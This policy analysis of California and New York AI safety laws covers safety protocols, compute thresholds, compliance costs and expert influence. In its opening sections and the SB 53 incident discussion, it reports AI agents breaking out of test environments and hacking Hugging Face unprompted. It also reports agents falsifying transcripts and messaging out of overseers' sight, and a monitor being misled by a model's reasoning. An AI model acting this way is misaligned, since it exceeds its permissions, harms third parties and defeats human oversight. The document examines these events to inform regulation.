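These cases show that models can cross boundaries without being asked to. Models from four developers did so, and in the Hugging Face attack the models broke through the barrier themselves.

The cases are less independent than they appear, however. One testing company, Irregular, ran the exercises behind the Meta and Google cases, one of the OpenAI cases and all of Anthropic's, and the same kind of mistake left the internet connection open. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the models' "successful efforts" to get online from several test environments and called for federal standards on testing and containment. That description fits the Hugging Face case but not the Irregular ones, in which people had left the connection open. An accurate description supports containment rules just as well, because a developer required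 to check its own test environments and its contractors' would probably have prevented most of these break-ins.

The cases do not prove that mass harm is near. The developers and AISI reported no injuries, and the known damage consists of stolen data, exposed credentials, deleted records and the cost of cleaning up. This falls far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The models were also doing hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

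But the amount of harm depended partly on which systems the models happened to reach. An agent that breaks into a hospital's systems to improve its test score could hurt patients even if that isn't its goal. OpenAI and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, both called OpenAI's case a "warning shot". Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get.

Monitoring is somewhat reassuring, though less than it was. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and no agent in them effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. But in the Hugging Face attack, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the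 monitor to treat the target as simulated.

### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

Some supporters of SB 1047 warned of severe danger within a year. No catastrophe followed in that time, but they were close if they meant abilities that called for new precautions, since Anthropic added its precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The four professors who wrote to Newsom in August 2024 were more careful and expected some of the risks to emerge within years. It is still too early to judge their forecast for mass harm.

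SB 1047 covered serious crimes by a model acting largely on its own, a fear the Chamber of Progress mocked as science fiction. Less than two years later, hundreds of agents organised a break-in that no human directed. The damage was far below the bill's threshold, but the break-in showed that models can act this way. The biological scenarios might still turn out to be science fiction.

The best forecast from SB 1047's opponents was Zoe Lofgren's warning that the science of testing models was immature. Two years later, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and AISI, a specialist testing body, had not anticipated what its agents would do. In several cases, the safety test itself put outsiders at risk. These failures are a reason to doubt any law that treats a passed test as proof of safety. They are also a reason to regulate how developers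 carry out tests, which the bill's critics rarely discussed.

### How far experts agree

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, before any of these events. It had 2,778 participants, about 15 percent of those invited. In one version of the main question, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

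These figures show that concern about extreme risks extended beyond a fringe. They are less useful to a legislator, because the question had no deadline and concerned an outcome far worse than the harms these laws define. An expert could think extinction almost impossible and still expect an attack that kills 50 people.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. When the 2026 study put a similar question to the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean estimate was 50.5 percent, and the study attributed much of the difference to self-selection. Expert surveys probably have a milder form of the same problem, since most people ignore the invitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 163 (20 percent) completed it. It asked how severe each kind of harm might be within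 five years, which is a more useful question than the 2023 survey's. But its sample included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that people can work on a joint account of the evidence while disagreeing about what the law should do. Its many contributors include Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who campaigned for SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that safety is a property of a model.

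### Results that should change minds

Both sides would learn a lot from a larger version of the laboratory trial with current models. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Opponents could no longer fairly say that models add little to a search engine if AI doubled the rate, and advocates should stop treating help for beginners as a leading reason for these laws if a trial of that size found no benefit.

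Opponents of legislation should take the risk of cyberattacks more seriously if models start to succeed in attacking simulated networks with live defenders. Advocates should be less confident about that risk if losses from real attacks fall as models improve, because that would suggest that the models help defenders more than attackers.

The 2026 cases should already have made anyone who thought that models do only what people ask more concerned about loss of control. A break-in during ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on, would be much stronger evidence, because test conditions could not explain it. An advocate should be reassured if newer models reliably stop at the boundary. Anthropic's simulated replay shows some progress. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time. But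 the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the replay cannot settle what they would do to a real company.

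## Do developers keep safety promises without a legal duty, and with one?

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety protocols for their most capable models before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. No law enforced the promise, but anyone could check whether a company had published something by the deadline. In January 2026, California's SB 53 made much the same promise a legal duty for large developers.

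### After Seoul

The companies also promised that each protocol would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below the thresholds. As CSIS points out, the commitments did not protect whistleblowers, so an employee who saw a company break them had only ordinary employment law for protection.

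Twelve companies had published protocols by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). About two in five signatories had therefore not published one, which was the simplest part of the promise.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit began, so the promise made there can't have been the reason. It probably did prompt Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. The draft covered only future models, and xAI took more than six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

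A company could also publish a protocol on time but be slow to show that it was following it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

Some companies weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, though it said it would announce any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Its leaders told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. They may be right, but each company's promise now depends partly on its least careful rival. Bores had warned of this kind of race when he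 argued for the RAISE Act.

### How much the protocols promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve protocols on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to dangers, and who inside the company decides and checks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

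These low scores come from comparing a very young industry with some of the most heavily regulated ones in the world. It is fairer to compare the companies with what their competitors had already promised. A hypothetical company that matched the best protocol on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of the protocol | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
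|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest on governance, where companies have the weakest excuse because appointing an executive responsible for risk requires no new science. The median company scored zero on having such an executive, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Analysing a model's risks is harder, and even the best protocols scored badly on it.

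The most important weakness for a legislator is probably the vague wording. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, a promise they could keep without ever pausing.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores are based on what companies write down, and a company may do more or less than that. Companies get credit for including a commitment whether or not it would work, and the scoring involves subjective judgment. The researchers also did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took the ideal protocol from SaferAI's own earlier proposal, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently. The gaps between companies are more informative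 than the exact percentages.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety protocol and follow it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published protocols before Newsom signed the law, so the publishing requirement changed little for them. The legal duty to follow the protocol was new, and a developer that violates it can be fined up to $1 million.

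That gives a company a reason to be careful about which promises it puts in the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older, better-known policy as a voluntary one. The promise it dropped two months later was in the voluntary policy. SB 53's rules on following a protocol and explaining changes to it presumably apply only to the compliance framework. A developer could use this arrangement to experiment with ambitious promises that it would never risk in a binding document, or to keep the binding document easy to comply with.

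The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI treated the new model as high-risk but, according to the Midas Project, released it without those safeguards.

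OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, where it explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

Both readings may have been reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the promise, decided what it meant and published the clarification with the product it was defending. A judge could reject that interpretation only if the Attorney General brought a case. Stelling and colleagues had noted a few months earlier that nobody knew what would legally count as a violation. That was still unclear after the dispute because no court had ruled on it.

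Other basic questions were still open in November, more than ten months after the law took effect. In a report that month, Singer and colleagues advised California on which companies the law should cover, how detailed their protocols should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most, because a vague protocol is hard to break. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and one of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

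Outside assessments of the law differ mostly in what they expect from it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, and as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The Codex dispute fits the second view better, because transparency let outsiders notice a possible breach but gave them no way to determine whether one had occurred.

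### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported to California. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Outsiders can still assess whether the law required a report of a known incident.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents does not clearly fit any of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident:

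- **Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that causes death or injury.** The agents took data and credentials from Hugging Face, but there were no reports of injuries.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the same gap applies.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The known damage came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
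- **Deception of the developer to get past its controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.** This is the closest match. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts and exchanged messages that OpenAI had meant to prevent. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty.

The case therefore depends on whether the deception showed a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 provides no way to measure that. The state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan's office later said it was unclear whether developers had to report any of the year's incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). That seems a better description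 of the law than the state's conclusion. Under either reading, a company would have had a respectable legal argument for staying silent.

OpenAI did not stay silent, but SB 53 deserves little credit for that, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

Attacks that no victim notices are a bigger problem. OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Some of these cases may have been trivial, but a regulator that relied on SB 53's loss-of-control reports could have received none and might have concluded that OpenAI's containment was working.

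SB 1047 would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches also suits the case better than anything in SB 53. Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. OpenAI itself asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

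Bauer-Kahan's new bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which caused no known injuries. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, a requirement that would have covered the attack. However, officials who receive hundreds of reports about harmless mishaps may miss the serious one. A narrower rule could cover only cases in which a model reached systems outside the company or got past a control meant to contain it.

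### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On November 16, he announced a lawsuit accusing the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

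However, the laws Bonta cites on the front of his complaint are California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 lets him seek a fine, while the older laws also let a court order a company to change what it does. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a company misleads many people.

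Bonta's accusations still overlap with what SB 53 was meant to prevent. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 would penalise that failure only if the policy was part of the published protocol. No court has yet tested these allegations.

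The complaint also shows that developers may disclose little even under a disclosure law. Bonta writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The confidential summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires might have warned officials about weak containment, but outsiders can't tell what was in OpenAI's summaries.

States without a frontier safety law also put pressure on OpenAI. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of attorneys general who told the company that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. So Bonta could probably have opened California's investigation even if Newsom had also vetoed SB 53, and it would be a mistake to count the investigation as an effect of that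 law.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report broken protocols. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

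The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

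The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even by a safety researcher, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. It would help to see the messages to METR and the exact policy, and to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar disclosures.

SB 53 might not have protected Korbak even if his account is entirely correct. The law bars retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, had already criticised the late amendments that narrowed which employees could qualify, but the dismissals suggest a separate gap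 in whom those employees can safely tell.

This matters because outside evaluators learn much of what they know from staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. If researchers think a careless message to an evaluator could get them fired, they will send fewer messages, and evaluators will miss some of the information they most need. The dismissals may have had this effect even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason for them.

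### Outside auditors by December 31

The newest promise is a voluntary federal accord on AI safety, which President Trump signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on September 29, 2026. It had no schedule until December 3, when the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on one, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). By December 31, each company must set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

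The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and Faisal reports no penalty for missing the dates. The Seoul commitments are similar in this respect. The first deadline is easy to meet, because a company can sign a contract on December 31 without letting the auditor see anything important. An auditor who examined only released products would have learned nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which came from experimental models inside OpenAI. The promise's value will depend on what the auditors can see, who reads their findings and what happens after a bad finding.

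If the companies do give their auditors real access, however, a voluntary accord will have produced outside checks a year before Illinois's audits begin. That would be some evidence that voluntary commitments can work, though weak, because companies sometimes keep promises when they expect a law if they don't, and these companies are under government pressure. The same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and several bills in Congress would make audits compulsory.

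### Telling the law's effect from old habits

The case that SB 53 changed behaviour is strongest for practices that developers followed inconsistently before the law. One is publishing a safety report at the same time as a new model, which SB 53 requires of frontier developers. Before this was required, even Google, a leading company, published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model. Publishing a safety protocol is a weaker test of the law's effect, because the leading companies already did it.

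A researcher could record how many days developers took to publish a safety report after each major model release from 2024 to 2027. If the delays shrank after January 2026 for models above SB 53's compute threshold, but not for models just below it, the law would be a likely cause. If they shrank for both, the cause would probably be something else, such as customers' expectations or the European code.

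The protocols allow a similar comparison. Stelling and colleagues scored them before SB 53 took effect, so their results can serve as a baseline. If the same twelve companies were scored again in 2027, and the average rose by 12 points for those covered by SB 53 and by 7 points for the rest, the law could account for at most about 5 points of the increase. Even that estimate would be uncertain, because twelve companies is a tiny sample and the incidents of 2026 put more pressure on the largest developers, which are also the ones the law covers.

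Neither comparison would show whether companies do what their protocols promise. Somebody would have to check internal records to see how often a company kept specific promises, such as testing a model with its refusals removed, before and after the duty began. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors will have a reason to look at such records. If they can also examine records from 2025, they could compare how often the same company kept its promises with and without a legal duty.

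## Whom the rules should cover and what they cost

Only developers that the law covers have a legal duty to keep their safety promises. Legislators have decided whom to cover based on the amount of compute used in a training run, the cost of that compute, and the company's revenue. SB 1047 combined compute with cost, and SB 53 combines compute with revenue.

None of these tests measures how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues thought legislators might do better to use the results of risk evaluations, or a model's observed effects once people use it. But both come too late to trigger a duty to protect a model from theft during training.

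Outsiders also need some way to check the number. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools, but in practice each employer decides whether its own tool is covered by the law. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from only 18. Compute is easier to check, because whoever runs the data centre can confirm roughly how much a developer used.

### How much training reaches 10^26

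Developers train language models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations, which is SB 53's threshold.

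The word "active" matters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The unused parameters add to the model's size but add very little to its training compute.

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, for almost the same total.

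The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are bigger. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 104 billion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The table shows how much training data each model would need to reach the threshold.

| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 450 trillion |
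| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 520 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 160 trillion |

K3 would have needed about ten times as much data as K2 to reach the threshold, so it is probably below it. It could still be above, because reinforcement learning after the main training run also counts, and Moonshot did a lot of it.

K3's abilities are much closer to the frontier than its compute is. It came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of agentic office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it four to five months behind the best American models on a broader index of ability. That estimate places K3 slightly above GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk in February.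 A general index does not measure hacking, so K3 may be less dangerous than this comparison suggests. But none of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, and a developer below SB 53's threshold has no duty to publish any.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would probably cover K3, which would reach it with 16 trillion training tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for K2. Some Western developers also fall outside SB 53. Schwab and colleagues estimate that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere have used less compute than its threshold.

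### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Moonshot reported that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. At that rate, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 a year earlier, but the newer model would be exempt.

Training a model with any given dangerous ability takes less computing every year. Legislators could lower the compute threshold to keep up, but some supporters of compute rules want it to rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a rising threshold so that the rules affect only a few companies, each doing a frontier run once or twice a year. The disagreement is about the law's purpose. A law aimed at a particular danger needs a falling threshold, while one aimed at the leading companies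 needs a rising threshold because the most advanced model takes more computing every year.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation may cut the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model scored 92.8 percent on a test of competition mathematics, compared with R1's 97.3 percent. The gap was much wider on graduate-level science questions, where the smaller model scored 49.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent.

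That pattern is awkward for a catastrophic risk law because a small model that has lost most of its teacher's general knowledge might still be good at finding software flaws, which may be all an attacker needs. New York's original RAISE Act had a clause covering some distilled models, but California's definition does not.

Distillation has limits, though. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. A developer can also keep its best model private so that rivals cannot distill it.

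A compute threshold also ignores the computing power people use to run a model. If a model has a 2 percent chance of finding a working attack on each attempt, someone who lets it try 100 times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one, with no further training. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers quickly, as it often can with software attacks. They help less with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to test.

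Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it did enough extra computation while answering. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and probably few tasks would allow so large a reduction in training. But Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1, which popularised this approach, was trained with only 4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, o1 would have been exempt from both the heavier and the lighter duties.

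The rules could instead cover companies according to how much computing equipment they have. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes this test from one that counts what they use for training. The same chips can train models and run them, so a test based on equipment would cover both uses. It would also cover cloud companies that build no models, unless legislators excluded them.

Ansari would keep training compute as an easy first screen, followed by a closer look at the models it picks out, and so would Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53 leaves out the closer look, so whether a developer has duties depends on whether its model crosses the compute threshold, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

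### What cost and revenue miss

SB 1047's $100 million cost test used average cloud prices, which change. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If the price falls to $1.40, the same run costs $97 million and the model is exempt, although it is no safer.

The test also covers only a small part of what developers spend. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final run at about $5.6 million, a figure that excludes the earlier research.

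Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it for tax, but it is a weak indicator of what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties. SB 53 does count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

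A revenue test alone would also cover too many companies. Bommasani and colleagues warned that it could bring in huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this by applying the compute test first.

### The two complaints about small firms

In their letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade associations cited DeepSeek to argue that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". DeepSeek is a poor example because its V3 model used about 3 percent of SB 53's compute threshold, so DeepSeek would have been exempt for that model whatever its revenue. To cover V3, legislators would have had to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would have brought in many more companies.

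Opponents of these bills have also complained that they burden small firms. Ro Khanna made that objection to SB 1047, and Anthropic praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens". The two complaints pull in opposite directions, but a law could go some way towards meeting both. It might work like this:

1. Any developer above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, runs a short set of standard tests for dangerous abilities. The government pays for small companies' tests.
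2. A developer whose model shows no dangerous ability has no further duties beyond reporting incidents.
3. A developer whose model does show one has to protect the model and install safeguards, whatever the company's size.
4. Duties that mostly produce paperwork, such as quarterly summaries, depend on revenue.

This would spare most small firms, but not a small firm with a dangerous model. Legislators have to choose whether to cover that firm because of its model or exempt it because of its size. The design also depends heavily on the tests being accurate, since the developer of a dangerous model that wrongly passed would have almost no duties.

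### Estimates of the cost

Cost estimates for these laws are rough and often come from people arguing for or against the laws. Rinehart's estimate of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the RAISE Act, for example, came from language models. Anthropic's claim that SB 53 would formalise existing practice implies a low extra cost, but its letter gave no dollar figure. The trade associations complained of "significant costs" and gave no figure either.

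California's legislative fiscal analyses estimate what a bill will cost the state, including staff to read incident reports. They usually don't estimate what companies will spend to comply.

Estimates for other laws give some idea of the likely cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. The study covered products such as hiring software, which need much less testing than a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for mandatory cyber-incident reports to the American cybersecurity agency CISA, but that scheme would cover more than 300,000 organisations, while SB 53's heavier duties apply to a handful. Bommasani and colleagues expected incident reporting to be fairly cheap for AI developers,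 since a company pays only when it has something to report.

SB 53 also keeps some costs down by letting developers put the required disclosures in the safety reports they already publish with new models.

None of these figures comes from a covered developer's accounts. As a rough illustration, 20 full-time staff at $400,000 each and a $2 million audit would cost $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.02 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Fixed costs like these are the best argument for some kind of size test.

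Delay could cost far more than staff. If a new model would raise a company's $30 billion in annual sales by 10 percent, each month of delay costs the company $250 million in sales. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, so this cost should be small in California, but it could be the largest cost under a licensing law.

### Did developers leave or withhold models?

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned Wiener that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

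Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can test that prediction directly. SB 53 offers a weaker test, and so far there is little sign that developers are leaving California. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco, and both released several frontier models after the law took effect. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen it. This is decent evidence that a disclosure law with a $1 million maximum penalty does not drive developers away, but much weaker evidence about SB 1047, which was far stricter. The AI Alliance's similar prediction for New York is also untested, because the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

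Companies sometimes withhold models because of regulation. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was mainly about data protection, not catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty. This was speculation, but the federal government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the month before. If the suspicion was right, unpredictable federal power was a more likely cause than California's published rules.

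### When a rule pays for itself

A break-even calculation shows how likely a disaster has to be before a rule is worth its cost. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year in total and cuts the risk of a disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if:

yearly chance of disaster × damage × 0.1 ≥ $10 million

The yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster has to be at least 10 percent, while 0.1 percent is enough for a $100 billion disaster. If five developers each spend $10 million, the required chances rise to 50 percent and 0.5 percent.

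The two sides would put very different numbers into this formula because they disagree about the size of a disaster and about its chance, for which the evidence is still thin. American regulators often value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so 50 deaths would count as $650 million and a pandemic that killed a million people as $13 trillion. For such a pandemic, the $10 million rule would break even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 130,000. People who take that possibility seriously will therefore find almost any of these rules cheap, but others consider it science fiction and will leave it out of the calculation.

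Opponents also use a broader measure of cost. If the rule delayed that $30 billion company's model by a month, the total cost would rise from $10 million to $260 million, and a $100 billion disaster would need a yearly chance of 2.6 percent for the rule to break even. This estimate probably overstates the loss to society, because many customers would use an older model or a rival's in the meantime. But it leaves out research that never happens because a developer withholds a model's weights.

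The least certain number may be how much a rule reduces the risk. If the reduction is 1 percent instead of 10, the harm must be ten times as likely for the rule to be worth its cost. Anthropic argues that SB 53 only formalises existing practice. If so, developers that already do the work pay little extra, but the law also adds little protection. Its benefit then depends on how many of them would have stopped doing the work without it.

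## How much expert advocacy changed, and how far to trust it

Nobody can observe what developers would have done without SB 53. Experts' claims of credit for a law are hard to check for the same reason, since a bill that passes after famous professors endorse it might have passed anyway. The case for their influence is stronger if part of the text comes from them, if votes or public positions moved toward their view after they intervened, and if someone can give a credible account of what would have happened without them.

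### The professors' letter on SB 1047

The August 2024 letter from Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell does badly on all three counts. It proposed no wording. Eight days later Wiener amended the bill, mostly towards what Anthropic and the bill's critics wanted. Opposition to the bill grew in the Senate, and Newsom, one of the letter's recipients, vetoed it.

The letter may have stopped support from falling further. But the bill passed each house with eight votes to spare, so the letter could have decided the outcome in the legislature only by winning over at least nine members of one house.

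The groups that helped write SB 1047 had a more lasting influence than the professors who endorsed it. Although the bill failed, Bores modeled the RAISE Act on it, and SB 53 kept its compute threshold.

### The California working group

Newsom's working group is the expert effort most likely to have changed a law. SB 53 gained its duties to publish a protocol and report incidents only after the group had recommended more disclosure and a system for reporting harm. Newsom then accepted a compute threshold he had once criticised. Without the group, the most likely result would have been a bill without those duties, or another veto.

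However, Newsom chose the group's leaders, so their report may have given him reasons for something he already wanted to do. Legislators also followed the group least where companies objected most. The group had emphasised independent checks, but legislators removed the audits from the bill in September. Anthropic had also asked for published protocols in July 2024, before the group existed.

### The RAISE Act campaign

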